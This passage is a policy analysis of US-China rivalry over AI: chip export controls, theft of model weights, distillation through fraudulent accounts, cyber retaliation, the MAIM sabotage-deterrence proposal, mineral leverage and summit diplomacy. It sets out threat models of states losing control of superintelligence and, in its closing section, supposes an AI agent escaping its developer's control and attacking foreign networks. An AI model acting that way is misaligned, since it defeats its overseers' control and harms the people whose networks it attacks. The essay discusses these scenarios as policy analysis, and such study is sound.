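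Chinese engineers have overcome technical limits before. In September 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although American controls were meant to keep Chinese factories at 14 nanometres or above. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says that officials also underestimated how far a developer could get by combining large numbers of weaker chips, even though this is inefficient.

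But the objection depends on China remaining a willing customer, and the H200 episode suggests it would not have. Months passed without a delivery after Washington offered those chips. American licence conditions may have caused some of the delay, but Beijing had wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. Selling China more chips would probably slow that effort somewhat without ending it.

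China's chip production is also still far below America's. Huawei announced that it would make 750,000 of its 950PR chips, which Moolenaar says is equivalent, adjusted for quality, to less than a week of American AI chip production. If that is a year's output, Huawei would need to double it annually for nearly six years to reach the current American level. The real gap may be smaller, since Moolenaar advocates tighter controls and Huawei is not China's only supplier. Chinese developers also don't need to match American chip production to build competitive models, as K3 demonstrated.

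To do without American chips, China needs domestic chips that can train a large model without failing. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Moolenaar says Chinese chipmakers bought $38 billion of foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, more than chipmakers in any other country, and still can't produce 5-nanometre chips at scale. How quickly China can replace American chips therefore depends heavily on whether the United States and its allies keep selling it those tools.

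## Could cyber retaliation or threats of sabotage deter theft?

American cyber operations can break up individual hacking campaigns, but eight years of them have not visibly reduced Chinese hacking, so they are unlikely to deter an intelligence service that badly wants a frontier model. A more radical proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on threats to sabotage a rival's AI project. Those threats are meant to deter a rival from seeking dominance, not from stealing technology, and they work only if rivals can spy on each other.

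### Treating theft as a strategic attack

Heiding and Inglis propose treating large-scale AI theft as a strategic attack and allowing cyber countermeasures that disrupt the adversary's infrastructure. They do not say how much theft counts as large-scale or which infrastructure they mean. Their proposal could therefore cover anything from disabling a server that holds stolen model weights, which would be a limited response, to cutting the power to a Chinese city, which would be far out of proportion to the theft.

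International law also limits what Washington could do. A state that has been wronged by another may respond with a countermeasure, an act that would normally be illegal. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 rules, the injured state must aim to make the other state stop or repair the harm, not simply to punish it. The response must be proportionate to the injury, reversible where possible, and free of military force. Before acting, the injured state must normally demand that the other state stop, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

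These rules fit AI theft badly. Many international lawyers think peacetime spying is not illegal in itself, although particular methods may be. Washington would have to argue that copying a model's weights broke some other rule, such as respect for American sovereignty, and Beijing could then use the same argument against the NSA. The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi would not help much because it was a political promise, not a treaty.

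The legal case is even weaker for distillation. A company's conduct generally counts as the state's only if the state directs or controls it, and the public evidence does not show that for these campaigns. Sanctions are legally simpler, because a country can usually refuse to trade without first proving that another state broke international law. In April 2026 Paul Nakasone, who formerly led the NSA and the military's hacking force, US Cyber Command, suggested how the administration might respond to distillation. According to Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models*, he mentioned export controls, diplomatic protests and technology restrictions, but not cyber operations.

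### What the American cyber strategy promises

The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (March 2026) promises to use "all instruments of national power" to impose heavier consequences for aggression. It describes intellectual property theft as one of the greatest threats to the world's economies and promises to secure American AI models and data centres, but it doesn't specify a penalty for stealing a model.

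Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said that adversaries' "risk calculus" did not seem to be "calibrated correctly", according to GovCIO Media's *U.S. Cyber Strategy Aims to Reset Adversaries’ Risk Calculus Amid Iran Threats* (2026). His point resembles the deterrence-gap argument but applies to hacking in general. Trump's cyber strategy never mentions China, as Ferren points out in *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats*. It has only four pages of substance, and Cairncross called it a statement of intent, with specific actions to follow.

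One of those actions was a memorandum, signed by President Trump on 12 August, that lets approved American companies hack foreign criminal groups. An official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must both approve each operation in writing. Companies must put up at least $1 million, which they lose if they break their contract, and they may not carry out operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, according to Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026).

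This programme does little about theft by a state. Volz reports in *Trump gives green light to US companies to aim hacks at cybercriminals* that it covers only criminal groups considered separate from foreign governments. A reseller that opens Claude accounts with stolen payment cards could conceivably qualify, but the memorandum is aimed at crimes such as ransomware and phishing. AI developers would also have reasons not to volunteer. Much of the permitted hacking remains illegal in other countries, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations* (2026), and the targets could retaliate against companies that already struggle to protect their own systems.

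The administration has acted against Chinese state hackers too. *National Cyber Director Selected* (Tulsa Today, 2026) reprints a White House list of achievements that includes seizing hacking platforms that Chinese state-sponsored groups used against American infrastructure, and charging 12 Chinese contract hackers and law enforcement officers. Those charges date from March 2025, a year before the strategy, and nothing on the list is a response to AI theft. According to Ferren, the administration paused planned sanctions over the Salt Typhoon campaign to protect trade talks with Beijing.

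The strategy remains in force, but Cairncross, who was supposed to turn it into specific measures, lost the job in November 2026 after a string of technology outages. Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as the next director. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, is running the office until the Senate confirms Davies, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

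### How persistent engagement works

Cyber Command has followed the doctrine of persistent engagement since 2018. Its operators look for the servers, tools and access that foreign hackers are preparing to use, and disrupt them before or during an operation, instead of waiting for an attack and then threatening a penalty.

The American scholars Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett developed the theory behind it. They argue that rival states are in constant contact on computer networks, so a country that waits to respond gives up the initiative. They also expect each side to learn from repeated clashes what the other will tolerate, which should make the competition more stable.

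Cyber Command might stop a theft of model weights by disabling the malware that hackers planned to use or wiping the server where they were collecting stolen files. It would have to act early, because once the thieves have moved the weights to an offline machine, Cyber Command probably can't delete every copy.

Distillation gives defenders more time, because campaigns often run for weeks and rely on large networks of accounts and servers. American courts can authorise the government to take over servers used for hacking. *The Cyber Gap*, by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, recommends more of these takedowns against Chinese hacking networks. If courts allowed the same approach against resellers' servers in the United States, officials could interrupt distillation without attacking anything in China. The resellers would probably rebuild, as they do when Anthropic bans their accounts, but each rebuild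 would take money and time.

### Has it reduced hacking?

Cyber Command has had successes against smaller opponents. It dismantled the Islamic State's online propaganda network, countered Russian election interference and disrupted ransomware groups, according to Ferren in *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat*.

Ferren thinks China is a much harder target. American hackers must get into a Chinese network and stay there long enough to build tools for that system, and China's internet filters and domestic technology make this difficult. Even if they succeed, the Chinese agency can move its work to another contractor. Ferren also doubts that threats of cyber retaliation would help, because Beijing considers the technology it gains from spying essential.

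Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, test the doctrine by asking whether state-sponsored attacks have become fewer or less severe. They find no obvious reduction after eight years. They add that the fall in Chinese hacking in the mid-2010s followed American political pressure rather than a military operation.

This test can't settle the matter, because hacking might have grown even more without the doctrine and some successes are probably secret. Supporters also define success differently. *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, published in The National Interest, argues that a state can succeed by limiting what its rival gains. By that standard, the doctrine would be working if China launched as many attacks as before but took less. But nobody has published evidence that Chinese hackers now take less.

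In October the doctrine's three main theorists replied in *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder* (2026), noting that their ideas have spread to the strategies of numerous countries. That spread shows that governments find the theory persuasive, but not that it reduces theft. Outsiders could better judge whether it does if the Pentagon said in advance what success would look like and how long it should take, as Healey had earlier proposed.

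The United States may still have good reason to continue these operations despite their poor results against China. Models lose value so quickly that delaying the theft of one by six months may be worth the effort. *The Cyber Gap* concludes that the operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns without meaningfully reducing Beijing's capacity, but it recommends giving them priority, alongside stronger defences and economic penalties. *Resilience Without Capacity* (Humpal, Noyes and Valentine, 2026) also supports the strategy's emphasis on offence but warns that the government is cutting the capabilities the strategy depends on. CISA has lost about a third of its staff, and Cyber Command has also had to support the war with Iran.

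### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual work.

1. A country starts a project that could produce superintelligence.
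2. Its rivals find out, mainly through spying.
3. The rivals see a threat to their survival whether the project succeeds or fails, because the country could use the AI against them or lose control of it.
4. They sabotage the project, secretly at first if they can, then with open cyberattacks or even by bombing data centres.
5. Because every country expects this, none makes an all-out attempt.

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nations came to accept that any bold attempt to dominate the others risked provoking a pre-emptive strike, and that AI is creating a similar standoff. They therefore warn against an American crash programme to build superintelligence, which they expect would typically lead to extreme escalation.

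The analogy with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, which is hard to miss, and each side keeps enough weapons safe to respond afterwards. Under MAIM, a country has to act before its rival finishes a project, based on a judgement about what that project might become. If it waits too long, it may be unable to respond.

### Why MAIM would not stop theft

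MAIM is a threat against the country that is pulling ahead, but theft mostly helps a country that is behind. A Chinese model that imitates Claude and trails the frontier by half a year does not threaten anyone's survival, so a threat to destroy the data centre that trained it would not be credible. At present, MAIM would restrain American developers more than Chinese ones.

MAIM also depends on successful espionage. If Beijing could not see into American projects, it would not know when to act, and Washington would have the same problem with Chinese projects. So a government that relied on MAIM would have to accept some of the spying that deterring theft is supposed to prevent.

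Protecting weights conflicts only partly with leaving AI projects open to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue groups. Limits on how fast data can leave a building would stop a thief from copying weights without stopping a saboteur from attacking the building's power or cooling. But the completely isolated research network that SL5 requires would keep out spies as well as thieves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

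The possibility of theft may sometimes make sabotage less likely, because a country that can steal a rival's new model expects to catch up and so has less reason to destroy the project. Better security removes that option, so a government planning for SL5 should also plan how to reassure its rivals. Weights still need protection, since criminals could steal them too.

### Could each side see the danger in time?

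Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, has argued that MAIM fails because states cannot reliably observe each other's progress. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether it is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. An important new algorithm might leave no visible trace.

Even good intelligence would produce mostly false alarms if dangerous projects were rare, as with the search for distillers among honest customers. Suppose 2% of the large projects a country watches are dangerous, and its analysts flag 90% of those but also 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 18 dangerous ones and 49 harmless ones. Nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false, and each could lead to an attack. These numbers are invented, but they show why threatening to attack on suspicion is riskier than threatening to respond to a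 missile.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied to critics that deterrence is still the best option available. They argue that a country that feared a rival's project would have reason to sabotage it whether or not anyone had adopted MAIM, so governments should try to make the standoff safer. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the danger, but it does not solve Arnold's problem, because a country still needs to know what its rival is doing. Spies could provide some of that information because many AI companies protect themselves poorly, but better security would then make deterrence less effective.

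The threshold for an attack is also vague. One candidate in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems improve AI with little or no human involvement. Developers are handing research over to AI gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a project crosses that threshold. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, distinguish threatening projects from ordinary uses of AI, and build data centres away from cities. Inspections could also help, but they would require cooperation that the rivals currently lack.

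### Would retaliation escalate?

So far, cyber conflict has escalated less than many people feared. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis (2020) set out the optimists' case that states had not answered cyberattacks with conventional military force, and that there was at least as much evidence that hacking calmed crises as that it caused them. But they also warned that in an acute crisis, when war already seems likely, each side may be tempted to use its cyber weapons early because they work best as a surprise.

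An operation against a Chinese hacking server would carry much less risk during a calm period than during a confrontation over Taiwan. In a crisis, Chinese commanders might not believe that American hackers inside their networks had come only to recover stolen AI.

Misunderstanding could also start a spiral of retaliation when tensions are lower. Healey and Snyder explain that each side tends to regard its own operations as acceptable and the other's as violations. If Washington retaliates for a theft that Beijing considers ordinary spying, Beijing may see an unprovoked attack and retaliate in turn. They think such spirals are more likely when rivals compete for dominance, because each side then has a lot to lose by giving way. American leaders describe the AI competition as a contest for dominance.

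The relative calm of past cyber conflict may also become a poorer guide to the future. Cyberattacks have rarely had broad or lasting effects, partly because they require so many experts. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, expects AI agents to ease the shortage of experts. Retaliation could then do more damage on both sides than governments are used to.

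Critics add that the United States has more AI infrastructure for China to target. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, according to Foreign Affairs. But this also means the United States has more capacity in reserve. If each side lost data centres with 1% of the world's AI computing power, American companies would lose about a seventieth of their total and Chinese companies about a tenth, so China might well suffer more in a contest limited to data centres.

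China would have little reason to respect that limit. Dutch military intelligence considers China's offensive cyber capabilities equal to America's, according to SC Media's *Chinese, US cyber capabilities reportedly on par*, and Chinese hackers have already gained access to American infrastructure that they could disrupt in a conflict. Even weaker opponents have done damage. In July 2026, at least 12 states reported attacks on water utilities by Iranian-backed hackers, according to *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren, 2026). In several states, operators reportedly lost control of equipment and water pressure fell.

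Anne Neuberger's *China Is Winning the Cyberwar* argues that strong defences make threats of cyberattack credible. Beijing is less likely to believe an American threat if it knows that Washington fears retaliation. Securing water systems and power grids against cyberattack would do more to make Heiding and Inglis's proposal credible than a declaration alone.

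## How does China respond, and could an agreement restrain theft?

China's government rejects the American accusations, says that American companies distil Chinese models too, and promises to retaliate against sanctions. Its strongest means of retaliation is its control over rare earths and other critical minerals, which makes large American penalties expensive to impose. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but neither government has confirmed that the two discussed AI theft. A broad agreement against such theft would be almost impossible to verify. A narrow one against fraudulent accounts looks feasible, though it would prevent only some of the theft.

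### Beijing's case

China's commerce ministry has answered Washington at length twice, first on 27 July, after Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. The ministry said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and were a typical form of "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). It argued that Chinese models had been released very close in time to the American ones they supposedly copied. It also noted that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open models.

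China's second response came on 9 September, a day after the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of Chinese AI development. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that helps poorer countries catch up, and objected that security agencies were serving the interests of individual companies. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports that the ministry also accused some American developers of abusing their market power through "overly broad geographic restrictions" in their user agreements.

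The ministry's strongest argument is legal, since American lawyers also doubt that distillation breaks any particular statute. Its complaint about missing evidence is partly fair. The US government has not published what it knows about Moonshot, and the agencies' advisory lists models that did not exist when DeepSeek supposedly copied them. But Anthropic has published detailed counts, and Chinese researchers describe distilling American models in their own papers. The release dates count only against the charge of copying the newest models, because a developer can collect answers from older ones for months.

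Both statements mostly defend distillation in general. The more serious American charge is that companies got access through thousands of false accounts, and the complaint about geographic restrictions comes closest to answering it. That complaint implies that Chinese users had to get around unfair terms, but it does not explain the stolen payment cards.

### Do American companies distil Chinese models?

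At least one American lab says it has trained a model on material from a Chinese one. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its Inkling model on 15 July, twelve days before the ministry's first statement. The lab pretrained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then began post-training by fine-tuning it on material from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), this step used a small fraction of the computing power, and most of the rest went into reinforcement learning with more than 30 million practice attempts.

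Inkling scored higher than Kimi K2.5 on a test of agentic coding (63.8% against 51.3%) but lower on a broad exam taken with software tools (46.0% against 50.2%). So a developer can learn from another company's model and still do most of the work itself, which is roughly what Chinese developers say about their own models. But the borrowed material may still have been important despite its small share of the computing power, because DeepSeek's experiment with a Qwen model showed that fine-tuning on good answers can add a lot.

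The ministry claims that American companies have "extensively distilled" Chinese models, but the public evidence for that is thinner. The maker of Cursor built its own model on Kimi K2.5, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*, but adapting published weights is different from distillation, which means training on another model's answers. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) likewise describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

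Some American executives support the ministry's broader point. Elon Musk told a federal court in 2026 that distillation was "standard practice". The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it an important principle of open-source development and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage.

The charge of double standards is therefore fair against anyone who calls distillation itself theft, but not against those who make the narrower accusation of fraud. Thinking Machines used an openly published model and disclosed what it had done, while the companies Anthropic caught had hidden who they were.

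### What China guards

In July 2026 Beijing warned that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, posed a serious threat. Anthropic had hidden code in the tool to track users' locations, and removed it after critics complained that it invaded all users' privacy. Thorbecke (2026), in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, treats the episode as an attempt to prevent distillation that backfired. The episode also gave Beijing a concrete example of American software secretly collecting information about Chinese users, the kind of risk American officials usually attribute to Chinese technology.

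Thorbecke also cites a Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such limits would protect Chinese developers from imitation and keep capable hacking tools in China. They would also undercut the ministry's argument that China stands for openness while Washington hoards technology. The July statement itself gives technological self-reliance the same weight as cooperation.

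The United States and China each guard the technology in which they lead and object when the other does the same. In May, the White House raised concerns about China's existing bans and limits on selling equipment and technology for processing rare earths, according to fnnews (2026).

### Minerals as leverage

Rare earths are metals used in products such as strong magnets, lasers and jet engines. China refines most of the world's supply. It also dominates production of gallium and germanium, which are used in infrared sensors and some chips. American manufacturers cannot replace these supplies quickly, because new mines and refineries take years to build.

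Beijing used this advantage in the 2025 trade war. In the truce that followed, it promised to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on critical minerals and to stop retaliating against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). But shipments of rare earths have stayed far below their earlier level. In May 2026 China agreed only to address American concerns about shortages of metals such as yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. In September the two governments were still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels", according to a White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

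China also suspended, rather than repealed, its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension was due to end in late November 2026, and it is unclear whether China extended it. Because the underlying export-control rules remain in place, officials can quickly restore a ban or slow export licence approvals without an announcement.

This affects how seriously a Chinese developer takes an American threat. Washington gains from carrying out a penalty only if

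B > rL,

where B is what the penalty is worth to the United States, r is the chance that China retaliates because of it, and L is what the retaliation would cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sanctions on one developer would protect $1 billion of American advantage and that a cut in mineral supplies would cost $20 billion. Washington should then go ahead only if the chance of a cut is below 5%. A small penalty that Beijing would probably ignore, such as freezing a reseller's property, remains believable, while a full block on Alibaba does not.

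Retaliation would also hurt China, which would lose sales and give other countries a reason to build their own refineries. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in November that new rare-earth controls would end the truce and that Beijing should hold off, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Events in 2026 suggest that China's leverage delays some penalties but doesn't prevent all of them. The administration left DeepSeek off the Entity List to avoid raising tensions. Yet in October it sanctioned Linwei Ding's company, and in November it tightened chip controls despite Chinese threats of countermeasures. By then, a scandal over the head of Nvidia had made leniency towards China politically awkward. Stockpiles and refineries outside China would lower L and make American threats more believable.

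### Three summits and a truce

Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They expect to meet again in December in Miami, at the summit of the G20, a group of large economies.

| Meeting in 2026 | AI | Trade | Was AI theft or distillation raised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 14–15 May | Probably the first agreement to hold talks between governments | Plans for joint boards on trade and investment | No public confirmation |
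| Chengdu, July (officials only) | American complaints about collecting models' answers | | Yes |
| Washington, late September | Regular dialogue and an incident channel | Truce extended by two months to 10 January 2027 | No public confirmation |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Promise of more cooperation | No extension of the truce announced | No public confirmation |
| Miami, December (planned) | | Possible extension of the truce | |

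The Beijing summit produced few major new deals, according to The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). China mainly wanted time, and CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's talk of "strategic stability" as an attempt to extend the truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls.

The one confirmed exchange about distillation took place at a lower level, in Chengdu in July. US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that collecting American models' answers could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against actual theft but made no commitments, a US official told Reuters in a report carried by NDTV.

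In September, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the name comes from Trump, who thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The presidents also agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither government has said what would count as an incident.

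The Shenzhen meeting was the warmest of the three and took place on the day the American rule on overseas data centres took effect. China's account included promises of an action plan for stable relations and more cooperation on AI, but did not mention chip controls, rare earths or the truce. Analysts expect Trump and Xi to discuss the truce in Miami. If they don't extend it, it will end on 10 January, a week after a new Congress takes office with Democrats in control of both houses. Democrats have signalled that they will press for stricter controls on advanced chips.

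### What each side would want

In an agreement, Washington would want Beijing to stop intrusions into AI developers, the recruitment of insiders and distillation through false accounts. Beijing would want Washington to stop threatening sanctions and probably to loosen chip controls. A large deal that trades looser chip controls for restraint on theft looks unlikely while Congress is trying to make the controls permanent.

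An agreement about fraud is more feasible. Each government could promise to act against companies and resellers on its territory that use false identities or stolen payment cards to access the other country's AI services. Neither would have to change its position on whether distillation is theft. In return, Washington could promise not to sanction developers that comply. It would give up little by doing so, because it has not yet sanctioned a leading developer for distillation.

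Beijing could enforce such a promise. Resellers of Claude advertise openly on Chinese shopping platforms, where officials could easily find them. Beijing might also see some benefit in doing so. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who trained a model on answers from OpenAI's o1 warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

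But closing the resellers would anger many people who have nothing to do with distillation, including students and professors in China who use them to reach the best AI tools. Zilan Qian told Thorbecke that suspicions of systematic distillation across all reseller accounts are probably overblown. Chinese developers would also lose useful training material while chips are scarce. Even the smaller concession Beijing made in 2015 did not last.

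### Could anyone check compliance?

If American developers counted fewer suspicious exchanges after an agreement, that would be only weak evidence of a real Chinese crackdown. Suppose a crackdown is as likely to be fake as real. The count has a 90% chance of falling if the crackdown is real, and a 60% chance if it is fake, because distillers may hide better. A fall would then raise the probability that the crackdown was real only from 50% to 60% (0.45 / 0.75).

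Arrests of resellers, shop closures and court judgments would be better evidence, because they would require Beijing to act visibly. Developers could also plant harmless quirks in the answers they give to suspicious accounts, then check new Chinese models for those quirks. This would catch distillers however they got the answers, including by buying transcripts from a reseller. It works best on models whose weights anyone can download, so Chinese limits on foreign access would weaken it.

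Both governments would also need a way to settle disputes. Anthropic would have to show Chinese officials some of its evidence, which would help distillers avoid detection. An expert body that both sides trusted could review the evidence confidentially, but none exists for this purpose.

Nothing similar would work for model weights. A stolen copy can sit on an offline machine in an intelligence agency, and neither country would let the other inspect such a place, so any promise not to steal weights would depend almost entirely on trust.

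### When AI is both commercial and military

A ban modelled on the 2015 agreement, which covered only commercial theft, would be easy to evade. An agency that copied a frontier model could truthfully say it wanted the model for cyber operations, even if a Chinese company later learned from it.

An agreement could instead prohibit an act whatever its purpose, such as copying the weights of a model that its developer has kept private. The rule would be clear, but neither side could detect a breach. It would also favor the United States, which would give up little because it leads and can download many of the best Chinese models anyway. China would give up something valuable and would expect a large concession in return.

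A ban on theft for commercial purposes still makes some sense for distillation, because the main accused are companies that sell the resulting models to the public. It would also give algorithmic secrets some protection, since a government that kept its promise would not pass them to its developers. For weights with military uses, American developers have to rely on security.

### Can cooperation on AI risk survive?

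So far the dispute has not stopped the two governments from talking. The presidents set up the incident channel less than three weeks after the American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and on the day the new chip rule took effect, they promised further cooperation. In its September statement, the ministry threatened countermeasures but also offered constructive talks. Washington and Moscow likewise kept the hotline they opened in 1963 through decades of spying on each other.

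China has cut off talks before. In 2022 it suspended military and climate discussions after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Sanctions on a leading AI developer could provoke a similar response.

The two presidents also see the risks differently. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said in September that the technology must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

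Joint research on safeguards would require each side to reveal how its models work, and the dispute over theft makes that hard to accept. A warning that an AI agent has escaped its developer's control and is attacking foreign networks reveals much less. It could also stop the other government from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. The channel for reporting such incidents is therefore the form of cooperation most likely to last, if the two governments keep it out of their bargaining over chips, minerals and sanctions.
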